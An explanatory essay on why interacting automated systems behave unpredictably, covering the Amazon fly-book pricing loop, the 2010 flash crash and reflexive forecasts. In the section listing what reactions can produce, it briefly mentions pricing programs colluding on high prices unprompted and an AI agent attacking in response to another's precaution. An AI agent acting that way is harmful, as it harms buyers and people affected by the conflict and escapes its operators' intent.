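# Automated systems that react to one another: why their joint behaviour is hard to predict, and how to review one system's plan among many

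## Background: automated systems that react to one another

Automated systems set prices, place trades and carry out tasks in environments made up largely of other automated systems. Each responds to what the others do, so the outcome depends on the whole group. That outcome can be a crash, a price or a conflict that nobody who built or ran any one of the systems foresaw. A 2011 case involving two booksellers and one out-of-print textbook needs only simple arithmetic to follow, and it illustrates most of what makes such outcomes hard to predict.

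### The book about flies

In April 2011 a member of Michael Eisen's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, went to Amazon to buy a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's 1992 textbook of developmental biology. Amazon listed 15 used copies, starting at $35.54, and two new ones, the cheaper of which cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen at first thought it was a joke, but he then checked the page day after day and explained the pattern in the prices in a blog post, *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

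The new copies belonged to two sellers trading as profnath and bordeebook. Once a day profnath's price moved to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later bordeebook's price moved to 1.270589 times profnath's new one, and the next day the cycle began again. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives the opening price of the dearer copy, $2,198,177.95, and from there the two factors are enough to work out the rest (prices in millions of dollars):

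| Round | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.73 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 2.19 | 2.79 |
| 2 | 2.78 | 3.54 |
| 3 | 3.53 | 4.49 |
| 5 | 5.68 | 7.22 |
| 7 | 9.14 | 11.61 |
| 10 | 18.65 | 23.70 |

The computed figure is within about $40 of the peak Eisen saw on 18 April, $23,698,655.93, and rounding in the factors could account for the difference. Ten rounds also fit the dates, since CNN's *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011) reports that Eisen watched from 8 to 18 April.

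The prices climbed because the product of the two factors, 0.9983 × 1.270589, was greater than 1. It was about 1.268, so each full round multiplied bordeebook's price by that amount, and *n* rounds multiplied it by 1.268 to the power *n*. This per-round factor is the *loop gain*, the factor by which a disturbance has grown or shrunk after passing once round a circle of reacting systems. The disturbance grows if the loop gain is above 1. Eisen described this condition similarly, as two sellers responding to each other by "factors whose products were greater than 1".

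Either seller could have stopped the climb by changing one number. If bordeebook had kept its markup, profnath would have had to price its copy more than about 21 per cent below bordeebook's, because 1 ÷ 1.270589 is 0.787. At a factor of 0.75, for instance, the product of the two sellers' factors is 0.953, and the price of the $2.2 million copy would fall to about $1.36 million in ten rounds. If profnath had kept its factor, bordeebook would have had to cut its markup from 27 per cent to 0.17 per cent or less, because 1 ÷ 0.9983 is 1.0017.

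But neither change leads to a sensible price. If the product is below 1, the price falls every round and, with nothing else in the rules, keeps falling towards zero. Dice Insights' *Big Data Tools Could Crash Amazon Pricing* (2012) warned that prices could drop to almost nothing or climb to absurd levels. Rules that subtract a fixed sum have a similar problem. Hern (2012), in *Robo-pricing gone wrong*, quoted the *Financial Times* on software that always keeps a seller's price, say, $1 below its rivals'. Two sellers using that rule lower the price by $2 a round until it reaches a floor, if there is one. Victor Rosenman, the head of the repricing company Feedvisor, told CNN that price ceilings and floors easily prevent cases like the fly book. A ceiling limits how far the price can rise but doesn't change the loop gain.

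On 19 April somebody noticed the prices, and profnath's fell to $106.23. Bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.27059 times profnath's, so at least one of the pricing rules was still running. *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) reports a price of $237.19 on 23 April, and CNN found it at $976.98 the following Monday. The price was rising again, but neither figure fits the earlier sequence, so something in the settings or the timing had probably changed.

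A loop like this is easy to miss early on. Starting from $134.97, the original pair of rules takes about 41 rounds to reach the prices that Eisen first saw. After a week, the price is only about $713, which is high but not unheard of for a scarce scientific book. Outside observers also cannot tell what caused a strange price from the price alone. Language Log's *Book price puzzle* (2022) recorded an Amazon listing at $33,634.25 for a book on sale elsewhere for $17.76. The odd price was gone the next day, and the post left open whether a runaway program or a money-laundering scheme had caused it.

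### Two sensible rules

Neither bookseller answered CNN's questions, so the motives given here are Eisen's reconstruction. The seller profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to offer the lowest price by a small margin, such as $9.98 against another seller's $10.00. Bordeebook's rule is harder to explain, because a seller that asks more than a visible rival seems unlikely to sell anything. Eisen's preferred explanation is that bordeebook did not have the book. It had an exceptionally large record of good feedback, for which some buyers would pay extra. If an order came in, it could buy a copy elsewhere and resell it, so it set its price well above what it would have to pay. Pricing above the cheapest offer was common on Amazon. A researcher quoted in Northeastern University's *Northeastern researchers find that Amazon might not always be pitching you the best prices* said that 60 per cent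 of algorithmic sellers did so, though usually the difference was only a dollar.

Suppose each seller assumes the other's price will stay fixed. If bordeebook keeps its price at $100, profnath's rule gives $99.83, which wins any buyer who wants the cheapest new copy. If profnath keeps its price at $100, bordeebook's rule gives $127.06, which is enough to buy profnath's copy, post it and make a profit. Both calculations are correct, and they held for a few hours each day until the other program ran. The error is in treating the other seller's $100 as a fact about the market, when it is a response to the first seller's last price.

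Sellers still use simple rules of this kind. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that by 2015 algorithms helped to price about a third of the top 1,600 products on Amazon. According to *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026), rule-based tools remain far more common in online retail than programs that learn. The paper's dashboard, modelled on commercial ones, lets a seller match, exceed or undercut a rival's price by a chosen amount. The seller also chooses what happens when the result passes an upper or lower bound, a setting missing from the rules that priced the fly book.

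### Plans, reactions and loops

A *plan* is a course of action, or a rule for choosing actions, together with a forecast of what will follow from it. Profnath's rule was to price its copy at 0.9983 times bordeebook's price, and its forecast was that the copy would then be the cheapest and would sell. The *planner* is the automated system that produces the plan. It can be a simple rule like profnath's, a trained program, or an AI agent, which works out and takes a series of actions towards a goal. The *reviewer* is the person or system that decides whether the plan may go ahead. In 2011 the reviewer at each shop was whoever switched on the repricing program, and there is little sign that anyone did much reviewing.

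A careful reviewer at profnath would have found nothing reckless in its *reaction rule*, the rule that gives one system's action as a function of what other systems have done. The rule sets the price about a sixth of one per cent below a competitor's, and in a test on bordeebook's past prices it would have worked exactly as intended. But the two sellers' rules together multiplied prices by 1.268 each round, and that number appears in neither seller's settings because it is the product of their two multipliers.

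Engineers have long studied this situation, which they call feedback. Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, use the term for two or more dynamical systems that influence one another. They point out that reasoning from cause to effect then becomes circular, so one has to analyse the system as a whole. Feedback often keeps a system steady. The centrifugal governor of a steam engine closes the throttle when the engine speeds up, and insulin and glucagon together keep human blood glucose at about 90 milligrams per 100 millilitres. In both cases the response counteracts the disturbance, whereas the booksellers' responses reinforced each other.

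According to the small gain theorem, which FBSwiki's *Frequency Domain Analysis* summarises, a loop of two stable systems is stable if the product of their gains is below 1. A system's gain is the most it can amplify its input. Because the test uses this maximum, it is cautious, and many loops that fail it are still stable.

Stability in this sense means that disturbances die away. Economists more often ask whether anyone has a reason to change strategy. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each participant, from which none gains by departing alone. Outside an equilibrium, as Bichler and colleagues note, at least one participant has an incentive to move. The prices that reached $23.7 million for a book were clearly not in equilibrium, because profnath, if it really had a copy, could have gained immediately by cutting its own price to one that somebody would pay. Neither program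 checked for such gains. Each applied a fixed multiple that was a decent response at ordinary prices, and kept applying it as prices rose far above that level.

Even when participants reach an equilibrium, knowing this may not be enough to predict the outcome. Hillenbrand and colleagues analysed a game in which two sellers each commit to a pricing rule, and the rules then run against each other for 50 periods at whole-number prices from 2 to 10. The seller with the lower price makes the sale, and ties are decided at random. Their dashboard allows 67,068 different rules. The researchers computed the expected profits for every pair of rules and found that the sellers can sustain any price from 2 to 10 as an equilibrium. They also found equilibria in which prices cycle. A reviewer who knew that both sellers were in equilibrium would therefore still not know what customers would pay.

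### Three reasons why forecasts fail

A plan is only as good as the forecast inside it, and forecasts go wrong for reasons that call for quite different remedies.

The simplest reason a prediction fails is missing information. A bookseller who does not know that a publisher is about to reprint a textbook will overestimate what an old copy is worth. The reprint will happen whatever the bookseller predicts, and learning about it corrects the error.

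Another is *chaos*, which is motion under fixed rules in which tiny differences at the start grow until prediction fails. Weather is the standard example. Even with the right equations and excellent measurements, forecasts eventually fail because small errors grow. If an error doubles over some fixed interval, instruments a thousand times more precise extend the useful forecast by only about ten intervals. Forecasting the weather does not change it, however.

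Other automated systems and people, by contrast, may react to the plan once it is under way, or to a forecast of it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this made predicting society different from predicting nature. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts his 1928 argument that theory and statistics alone could never make economic forecasting possible, because a forecast affects what it predicts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives the examples of economic forecasts that influence market prices and election predictions that influence turnout. The problem can also arise without a published forecast. Each of the two booksellers acted on a private expectation, and the other's program responded to the action.

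Systems that react to one another can make a forecast wrong even when their behaviour is not chaotic. In the booksellers' loop, a 1 per cent error in the starting price is still 1 per cent ten rounds later, and Eisen, who had worked out both pricing rules, could predict the prices to the fifth significant digit even when they were absurdly high. Reactions and chaos can also occur together, as when learning programs adjust to one another and the resulting prices move chaotically. Bichler and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was no comprehensive theory of when automated pricing leads to equilibrium, collusion, cycles or chaos.

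Since both sellers' rules were fixed, profnath would have forecast correctly if it had known bordeebook's rule. But a seller needs to know how its rival will respond to the new plan, and prices recorded before the plan may not show this. Rules can also change once people start to use what they know about them. Eisen admitted to thinking about ways to exploit sellers who were so predictable. If a third seller had tried this, the new prices could have broken the pattern it was relying on.

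A reviewer's best response depends on which kind of failure is likely. If information is missing, more data helps. More data helps very little with chaos, so the reviewer does better to shorten the forecast or ask for a range of outcomes. If other systems react, the reviewer needs either some knowledge of their rules or a plan whose worst result is tolerable whatever the others do.

### What reactions can produce

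Reactions can produce results that nobody intended through several mechanisms. Amplification occurred in the fly-book case and among the trading programs of the American stock market in the crash of May 2010. A forecast can change the behaviour it describes, and it then comes true only if it is a *fixed point*, a forecast that remains true after everyone has reacted to it. Systems that learn from one another's moves may keep adjusting, in cycles or chaotically, without ever reaching an equilibrium. Pricing programs can reach and hold prices above the competitive level without being instructed to. Planners that rely on the same model or data tend to make the same choices, including mistakes, at the same time. An AI agent that mistakes another's precaution for an attack may attack in response.

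## The 2010 flash crash: amplification between trading programs

On 6 May 2010, trading programs drove the prices of more than 300 American shares and funds to absurd levels within about twenty minutes, whereas the two booksellers' programs had taken ten days to do this to one price. The consulting company Accenture traded at $39.98 a share at 2:46 in the afternoon, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Apple shares briefly traded at almost $100,000. The Dow Jones index of leading shares lost about 1,000 points and then regained nearly all of them in a quarter of an hour. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, point out that no economic news could explain the fall and that it is not visible in the day's opening and closing prices.

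An *order book* is an exchange's list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted, arranged by price. A *market maker* posts offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the difference between the two prices. A *futures contract* is a commitment to buy or sell something on a later date at a price agreed now. A *high-frequency trader* uses programs that react within thousandths of a second, trades very often and rarely holds much for long. A market is *liquid* if traders can buy or sell a lot there quickly without moving the price much.

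The crash started in a futures contract called the E-mini, whose value is $50 times the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. It trades only on the electronic platform of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), and its price usually moves before the prices of the shares in the index. Its nearest equivalent on the stock market is SPY, a fund that tracks the same index.

### The afternoon of 6 May

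Two regulators investigated the crash: the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares. Their staffs published the main findings in September 2010 as part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, reproduces the official chronology.

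Prices had been falling all day, volatility was unusually high and offers to buy were thinning out. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in shares it already owned. The program's target each minute was to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale would take. The sale was the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position so far that year.

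High-frequency traders, other intermediaries and some investors bought many of the first contracts. Arbitrageurs, who buy in one market and sell an equivalent at a higher price in another, bought E-minis and sold SPY or individual shares. This spread the selling from Chicago to the stock market. The high-frequency traders did not want to keep their contracts, and they rapidly resold the same contracts to one another. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. An earlier version of the same study, *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2014), puts the fall in the E-mini over those 13 minutes at 5.1 per cent.

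At 2:45:28, buy orders in the order book totalled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the depth at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the CME then stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause. The exchange reopened with an auction, as it does each morning. The price steadied at 2:45:33 and soon began to rise. By 3:08 it had almost returned to its level before the drop.

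Some shares and funds kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a chosen level. Falling prices triggered these orders when hardly anyone was buying, and prices fell further. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels.

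### A seller that speeds itself up

Large sellers often tie their pace to trading volume. Heavy volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, so a big order moves the price less. But volume is a count of trades, and one contract can trade many times. If the fund's program sells a contract to a fast trader, who sells it to a second, who sells it to a third, volume rises by three. The fund has sold only one contract, however, and none of the three traders wants to keep it. A minute later, the program sells 9 per cent of a volume that includes all three trades.

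In the lecture slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, Kyle (2014) argues that on 6 May the hot-potato trading raised volume, which made the program sell faster, and that the faster selling probably pushed the price further down for a while.

An illustrative model, far simpler than the market, helps to show when such a loop settles and when it runs away. Let V(t) be the number of contracts traded in minute *t*, and let B be the background volume, which would occur without the program. Let *k* be the number of times that intermediaries trade each of the program's contracts on among themselves. In minute *t* the program sells 0.09 × V(t−1) contracts, and each of them accounts for 1 + *k* trades, so

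V(t) = B + 0.09(1 + k)V(t−1)

The loop gain is 0.09(1 + *k*). If it is below 1, volume settles at B ÷ (1 − 0.09(1 + *k*)). If it is above 1, which happens once *k* passes about 10.1, volume grows without limit. Starting from V = B, the model gives these volumes, as multiples of B:

| k | Loop gain | After 1 minute | After 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
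| 5 | 0.54 | 1.54 | 2.12 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 1.81 | 3.78 | 4.74 | 5.26 |
| 12 | 1.17 | 2.17 | 9.21 | 27.20 | never |

The program barely disturbs the market if intermediaries keep the contracts they buy. But if they pass each contract on through five more trades, volume roughly doubles and the fund sells about twice as fast, even though the number of real buyers hasn't changed.

The fund chose the 9 per cent, but *k* depended on everybody else. Without knowing what *k* would be on the day, a reviewer at the fund could have asked how large it would have to be to make the plan dangerous. At 4.5 per cent, volume keeps growing only if *k* exceeds 21. A program that sells a fixed number of contracts a minute does not create a feedback loop through volume, although selling steadily into a falling market carries other risks.

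The model contains no prices and holds B and *k* constant, so it is not an estimate of what happened. The recorded volumes do suggest, however, that the loop mattered. On the three days before the crash, the E-mini traded about 2.4 million contracts a day, or about 5,900 a minute. At that pace, a program selling 9 per cent of volume would take about two hours and twenty minutes to sell 75,000 contracts. Kyle puts the actual sale at about 20 minutes. The program sold 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes, so at its target rate the market must have been trading close to 30,000 a minute.

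Kirilenko and colleagues found that volume per minute over the whole crash and recovery was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day. In the model, a rise that large requires a *k* of about 8.7, which is close to the threshold. But other sellers and bargain hunters were also trading more than usual that afternoon, so B had risen too and the true *k* was probably lower.

### What the fast traders did

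Much of what we know about the fast traders comes from transaction records that Kirilenko and colleagues obtained through the CFTC. For every regular E-mini trade in the main session from 3 to 6 May, the records show the accounts on both sides, the time to the second, and which side accepted the other's waiting offer. The researchers sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. They classed an account as an intermediary if it traded at least ten contracts on one of the first three days and ended the day, on average, holding no more than 5 per cent of its volume. Its holdings during the day also had to stay close to that closing level. The researchers called the 16 most active intermediaries high-frequency traders and the others, nearly 200 accounts, market makers. They based both groups on trading before the crash, so an account that traded differently on 6 May stayed in its group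 and the change would be visible there.

The intermediaries could take on few of the fund's contracts. Over the four days, the high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, the market makers together never held more than 1,500, and the two groups' combined holdings never passed 6,000. Yet while the price was falling, investors reducing their positions sold 33,944 more contracts than investors building up positions bought. Other traders bought most of the difference, and some of them could probably take more because they were selling shares at the same time. Kyle concludes that the high-frequency traders' holdings were too small to have caused or prevented the crash.

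To find out whether the fast traders changed their behaviour, the researchers compared changes in holdings with changes in price, second by second. On the three ordinary days, the high-frequency traders bought about 32 more contracts in a second when the price rose by one step than in a second when it did not change. The market makers sold about 14 more. During the fall on 6 May, the market makers' pattern changed significantly, but the high-frequency traders' pattern, taken as a whole, did not. Kirilenko and colleagues remark that a reader could not pick out the day of the crash from charts of the high-frequency traders' holdings without dates or prices.

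The test could have missed a moderate change, because the falling phase lasted 808 seconds, against more than 70,000 seconds of ordinary trading. It also combined 16 accounts, so one firm's withdrawal could have offset another's buying.

The same reaction rule can have different effects in different market conditions. The high-frequency traders bought during the first minutes, which slowed the fall. Shortly before the pause they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts, when hardly anybody was buying, and the price dropped significantly further. According to the earlier version of the study, they usually take the last few contracts on offer at the best price, just before the price moves, and then post their own offers at the next price. On a calm day this brings a price change forward by a few milliseconds. When heavy selling is already pushing the price down, it adds to the fall. The extra volatility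 then empties the queue at each price sooner, and the fast traders act faster still.

A reviewer who had approved one of these programs based on its record from 3 to 5 May would therefore have seen it behave in much the same way on 6 May.

Whether the fast traders steadied the market or unsettled it depends partly on which trades one counts. In each trade one side was waiting in the order book and supplied liquidity, while the other accepted the offer and used liquidity up. Kyle gives the high-frequency traders' share of both sides. The figures below cover trades in which a seller accepted a waiting offer to buy:

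| Contracts | Share of selling, 3–5 May | Share of buying, 3–5 May | Share of selling, 6 May | Share of buying, 6 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 34.2% | 34.5% | 26.3% | 30.1% |
| Last 100 before the price fell | 55.2% | 27.4% | 38.7% | 28.4% |
| First 100 after the price fell | 15.0% | 38.3% | 14.6% | 30.1% |

Over the whole of 6 May, the fast traders bought more from impatient sellers than they sold impatiently themselves, so on balance they supplied liquidity in these trades. Just before each fall in price they did the opposite, as they had done even more on the quiet days, when it caused no visible harm. But the figures cover the entire session, and the steep fall lasted only 13 minutes, so they cannot show who was supplying liquidity at the worst moment.

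### The dispute over causes

The official report attributed the crash to one large sale in an already strained market. The fund only sold, and its 75,000 contracts reached the market within about 20 minutes, when offers to buy were already scarce. They made up only about 1.5 per cent of the E-mini trading that day, but most of the other trading came from accounts that both bought and sold and ended the day with comparatively small positions.

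The data company Nanex raised a different objection, arguing that the fund's program had never sent an order that would trade at once, which would make the program harder to blame for pushing the price down. But as Kirilenko and colleagues note, Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who had the fund's own trading data, found that half of the program's sell orders were market orders, which accept whatever price is available.

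*The flash crash*, by Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), centres its explanation of the crash on arbitrageurs. Normally someone who sells E-minis in Chicago also reaches the buyers of SPY and of individual shares, because arbitrageurs buy in one place and sell in the other. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller has to find every buyer in a single market, and the price there must fall further to attract them. *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, by Menkveld (2017), reports that seconds before the crash, prices for the same thing drifted unusually far apart between trading venues, both for the E-mini and SPY and for the 31 shares that crashed hardest.

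In *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, an INSEAD Knowledge summary of the research, Yueshen adds that the shares in which arbitrage broke down first were the first to crash. When the price gap was widest, a trader could have bought the E-mini for over 1 per cent less than buyers were bidding for SPY. Arbitrageurs would normally close such a gap very quickly. The fund was selling the E-mini, so it was getting the lower price. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that this cost the fund between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2.4 to 5.6 per cent of the order's value.

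They call their evidence suggestive, which seems right. Kyle describes S&P 500 futures and shares as moving very closely together during the crash. Charts of such movements can hide short gaps, but this suggests that the link between the markets never broke completely. The gaps might also have been an effect of the fall, because traders who see prices moving erratically have good reason to distrust them and stay out.

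Aldrich and colleagues found one possible source of distrust. As the crash began, the public record of SPY trades started to run late, so traders who relied on it were looking at old prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the late trades began to carry a label marking them as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. But the five-second pause in Chicago came at about the same time, so it is unclear whether the labels, the pause or both helped the market recover. The researchers call this part of their work preliminary, and they could not tell whether the late data drove traders away or frantic trading made the reports late.

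Other research looks for warnings earlier in the day. Order flow is "toxic" to market makers when the people accepting their offers tend to know more than they do. The market makers then lose money and may withdraw. David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara measured this toxicity on 6 May and, according to Kirilenko and colleagues, found abnormal levels in the hours before the crash. That fits the thinning order book in the official account. But a measure that stays high for hours can at best show that the market was fragile, and it doesn't explain why prices fell sharply at about 2:42 rather than at noon.

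In April 2015, the American government named another suspect in the crash, Navinder Sarao, who traded futures from London. According to a summary of the CFTC's complaint by FIA (2019), the futures industry's trade association, Sarao had modified an ordinary trading platform to place four to six exceptionally large sell orders at once, each one price level from the next, and to move them as the market moved. The government alleged that he never intended the orders to be filled, a practice known as spoofing. Spoofing works by triggering other traders' reaction rules. A program that treats a mass of sell orders as a sign of falling prices may sell, which pushes the price down.

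Aldrich and colleagues tested this explanation by reconstructing the E-mini order book millisecond by millisecond, down to ten price levels on each side. Sell orders did accumulate in the hour before the crash, but only at prices some way from the current one. On the sample days the researchers examined, such distant orders had almost no bearing on later price movements. They concluded that Sarao's orders, even if illegal, were very unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the official account fits the data. They also argued that even if the crash would not have happened without him, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it. They admit that nobody can now rule out the possibility that some programs did watch distant orders and that other traders left the market as a result.

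Of these explanations, spoofing has the most direct evidence against it. The others could all be true: a fragile market, a program that sold faster as volume rose, and a failure of the arbitrage that would have spread the selling more widely. How much each contributed is unknown, and INSEAD Knowledge still describes the true cause as not understood. Nobody can rerun the afternoon with one participant missing, and researchers do not have the code of the programs that were trading. Even the account-level findings are hard to check, because the CFTC shut off academic access to the data after the first results appeared. Kirilenko and colleagues think other researchers are unlikely ever to validate the findings independently.

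### How typical the crash was

Market stress and heavy automated trading do not usually end in a crash. Aldrich and colleagues compare 6 May with 9 August 2011, when the CME handled more messages than on any previous day. Markets were again nervous, and between 2:15 and 3:15 p.m. the E-mini followed much the same path as in 2010, except that it did not crash. In the researchers' simulation, the likelihood of a crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up liquidity to slower investors who trade on what they think the shares are worth. Prices can briefly diverge from those values once the slower investors have left.

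The 2010 crash seemed an isolated event until 15 October 2014, when the prices of US government bonds shot up and fell back within minutes. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) write in *‘Flash Crash’* that this "flash rally" revived the discussion of how vulnerable liquid automated markets are. The rally also shows that such sudden moves can be upward. Comparing the two episodes in detail is difficult because the official joint staff report on the bond market (2015) grouped accounts by type of organisation, whereas the E-mini study grouped them by how they traded. A bank and a specialist trading firm that ran the same strategy could therefore be in the same group in the E-mini study but in different groups in the official report.

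A flash crash can start without a feedback loop. INSEAD Knowledge lists one in 2013 that followed a false report of explosions at the White House, posted by hackers on the Associated Press's Twitter feed. Many traders could have reacted to that report separately and still sold at the same moment. Their selling may have set off more selling, but it began with false information they had all received.

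Much smaller crashes, in single shares, are fairly common. Fast traders seem to do the most damage when several shares crash at once, and they have reason to stop buying then. A trader who buys from somebody in a hurry earns a small margin, but loses money if the seller knows bad news that the trader doesn't. A clumsy order may be the only cause of a drop in one share, but when hundreds drop together, as on 6 May, the sellers may well have heard bad news, and the usual margin no longer covers the risk of buying from them.

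## Forecasts that change what they forecast

The trading programs of May 2010 reacted to past prices and volumes. People and programs also react to forecasts. A *reflexive forecast* is one that affects the outcome it describes, because people or programs change their behaviour in response to it.

If the forecast is a single number *x*, let R(*x*) be the outcome after people respond to it. If R(*x*) is the same for every *x*, the forecast has no effect on the outcome, as with a forecast of tomorrow's rain. If R(*x*) varies with *x*, the forecast is reflexive, and it comes true only at a fixed point, where R(*x*) = *x*. A fixed point may not exist, and even if one does, people may not be able to find it.

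### Holmes and Moriarty

Morgenstern illustrated his 1928 argument about economic forecasting with a chase from a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes leaves London on a train to Dover, where he hopes to catch a boat to the Continent. Professor Moriarty, who wants to kill him, follows on another train. Each can get off at Dover or at Canterbury, the only stop on the way, and Holmes survives if they choose different stations.

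If Holmes expects Moriarty to go to Dover, Holmes should get off the train at Canterbury to avoid him. But Moriarty can predict this and get off at Canterbury too, in which case Holmes should stay on to Dover. Each step of reasoning reverses the previous answer. Morgenstern thought that public economic forecasts faced the same regress, because the public would react to the forecast, then to the forecast corrected for its reaction, and so on.

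In 1944 Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann solved the chase with probabilities. They gave Moriarty 100 for catching Holmes, −50 if Holmes escapes from Dover, and 0 if Holmes gets out at Canterbury while Moriarty goes on. In equilibrium Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 0.6 and Holmes with probability 0.4. Moriarty's expected score is then 40 whichever station Holmes picks, so Holmes gains nothing by changing his plan, and Moriarty likewise gains nothing by changing his. Each man can correctly predict the other's probabilities but not the other's station, and Moriarty catches Holmes 48 per cent of the time.

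### A forecast that survives the reaction

Morgenstern's pessimism about public forecasts lasted until 1954, when Herbert Simon published a reply and Grunberg and Modigliani published a similar one. Simon wrote about election polls, which may draw voters towards the leading candidate or towards the underdog. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) wrote about a forecast of a commodity's price, which changes what suppliers expect and therefore the price itself. They showed that some forecast is self-consistent if the response is bounded and continuous, meaning the outcome stays within fixed limits and a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

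The proof is short when the forecast is a share between 0 and 1. The outcome cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so the difference R(*x*) − *x* goes from zero or more to zero or less as the forecast *x* rises from 0 to 1. This difference cannot jump, so it must equal zero somewhere, and the forecast is true at that point. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to forecasts of many quantities at once.

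Suppose a traffic service announces the share *x* of drivers who will take a certain road tomorrow, and drivers avoid the road when *x* is high. The table shows three possible responses. In each case the service first announces 0.5, and each day after that it announces the previous day's actual share.

| Day | R(x) = 0.9 − 0.6x | R(x) = 1.3 − 1.5x, kept between 0 and 1 | R(x) = 1 if x is below 0.6, otherwise 0 |
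|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.550 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.540 | 0.475 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.576 | 0.588 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.554 | 0.419 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.560 | 0.292 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.561 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.563 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.562 | 0.000 | 0 |

With the response 0.9 − 0.6*x*, the fixed point is 0.9 ÷ 1.6 = 0.5625. Each correction changes the sign of the error and multiplies its size by 0.6, so after ten days the forecast is off by less than 0.0004. The service can make these corrections without knowing the formula.

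With the response 1.3 − 1.5*x*, the fixed point is 1.3 ÷ 2.5 = 0.52, but each correction now multiplies the error by 1.5. The service's first forecast is only 0.02 from the fixed point, yet by the ninth day its forecasts are swinging between an empty road and a full one. A forecast of 0.52 would have been correct throughout, and a service that knew the formula could have announced it on the first day.

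Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) made this distinction in *Reflexive Prediction*, replying to the philosopher Roger Buck. He had thought their theorem depended on a series of corrections that converges, which they called a tempting mistake. The theorem is about whether a true forecast exists, and repeated correction is only one way to look for it. Smaller corrections would find it here. If the service moves its forecast 40 per cent of the way towards the share it has just seen, the forecast goes from 0.5 straight to 0.52. Any other fraction below 80 per cent gets it there eventually.

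If everyone takes the road when the forecast is below 0.6 and nobody does otherwise, no definite forecast is true, because a forecast below 0.6 fills the road and any other leaves it empty. The theorem doesn't apply here because the response jumps at 0.6.

Even with a continuous response, the forecaster must know R to calculate the right forecast, including how far people will believe the announcement, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. Suppose half the drivers in the gentlest case ignore the service and go on expecting 0.5. The response becomes 0.75 − 0.3*x* and the fixed point moves from 0.5625 to about 0.577. If nobody knows how many drivers believe the service, a true forecast still exists, but the service cannot calculate it in advance.

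There can also be several true forecasts. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. A forecast that every depositor will withdraw money comes true if depositors believe it, and so does a forecast that none will. Both would be accurate, so accuracy alone gives the forecaster no reason to avoid the one that ruins the bank.

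Economists have also found limits to the theorem within their own models. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended the question to a general model of exchange under uncertainty. In that model, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

### The El Farol bar

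The road that is either full or empty has a well-known counterpart in economics. *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) describes 100 people who decide each week whether to go to a bar, modelled on El Farol in Santa Fe. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 people come. People decide without consulting one another and know only the attendance in past weeks. If they all expect a small crowd, they all go, and if they all expect a large one, nobody does. Any forecast they share about whether the bar will be crowded therefore turns out to be wrong.

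Arthur's simulation gave people different forecasts. He wrote several dozen simple rules for predicting attendance, such as repeating last week's figure, averaging the last four weeks, or using the figure from five weeks ago. Each person received a random set of rules (6, 12 or 23, for example) and acted on whichever had been most accurate so far. Nothing in the simulation was random after the rules were assigned.

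Average attendance always settled at 60. Regular cycles soon disappeared, because people whose rules predicted a crowd every third week stayed at home in those weeks. On average, 60 per cent of the rules in use predicted fewer than 60 people and 40 per cent predicted more, though the rules in each group kept changing. Arthur explains that if 70 per cent of the rules predicted a large crowd for some time, only about 30 people would come. Rules that predicted about 30 would then look accurate, and more people would use them.

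Arthur thought this argument would be hard to make exact. Zambrano (2004) later treated the bar as a game, calculated its equilibria in mixed strategies (in which people choose at random with set probabilities), and mathematically analysed the learning method that Arthur had only simulated.

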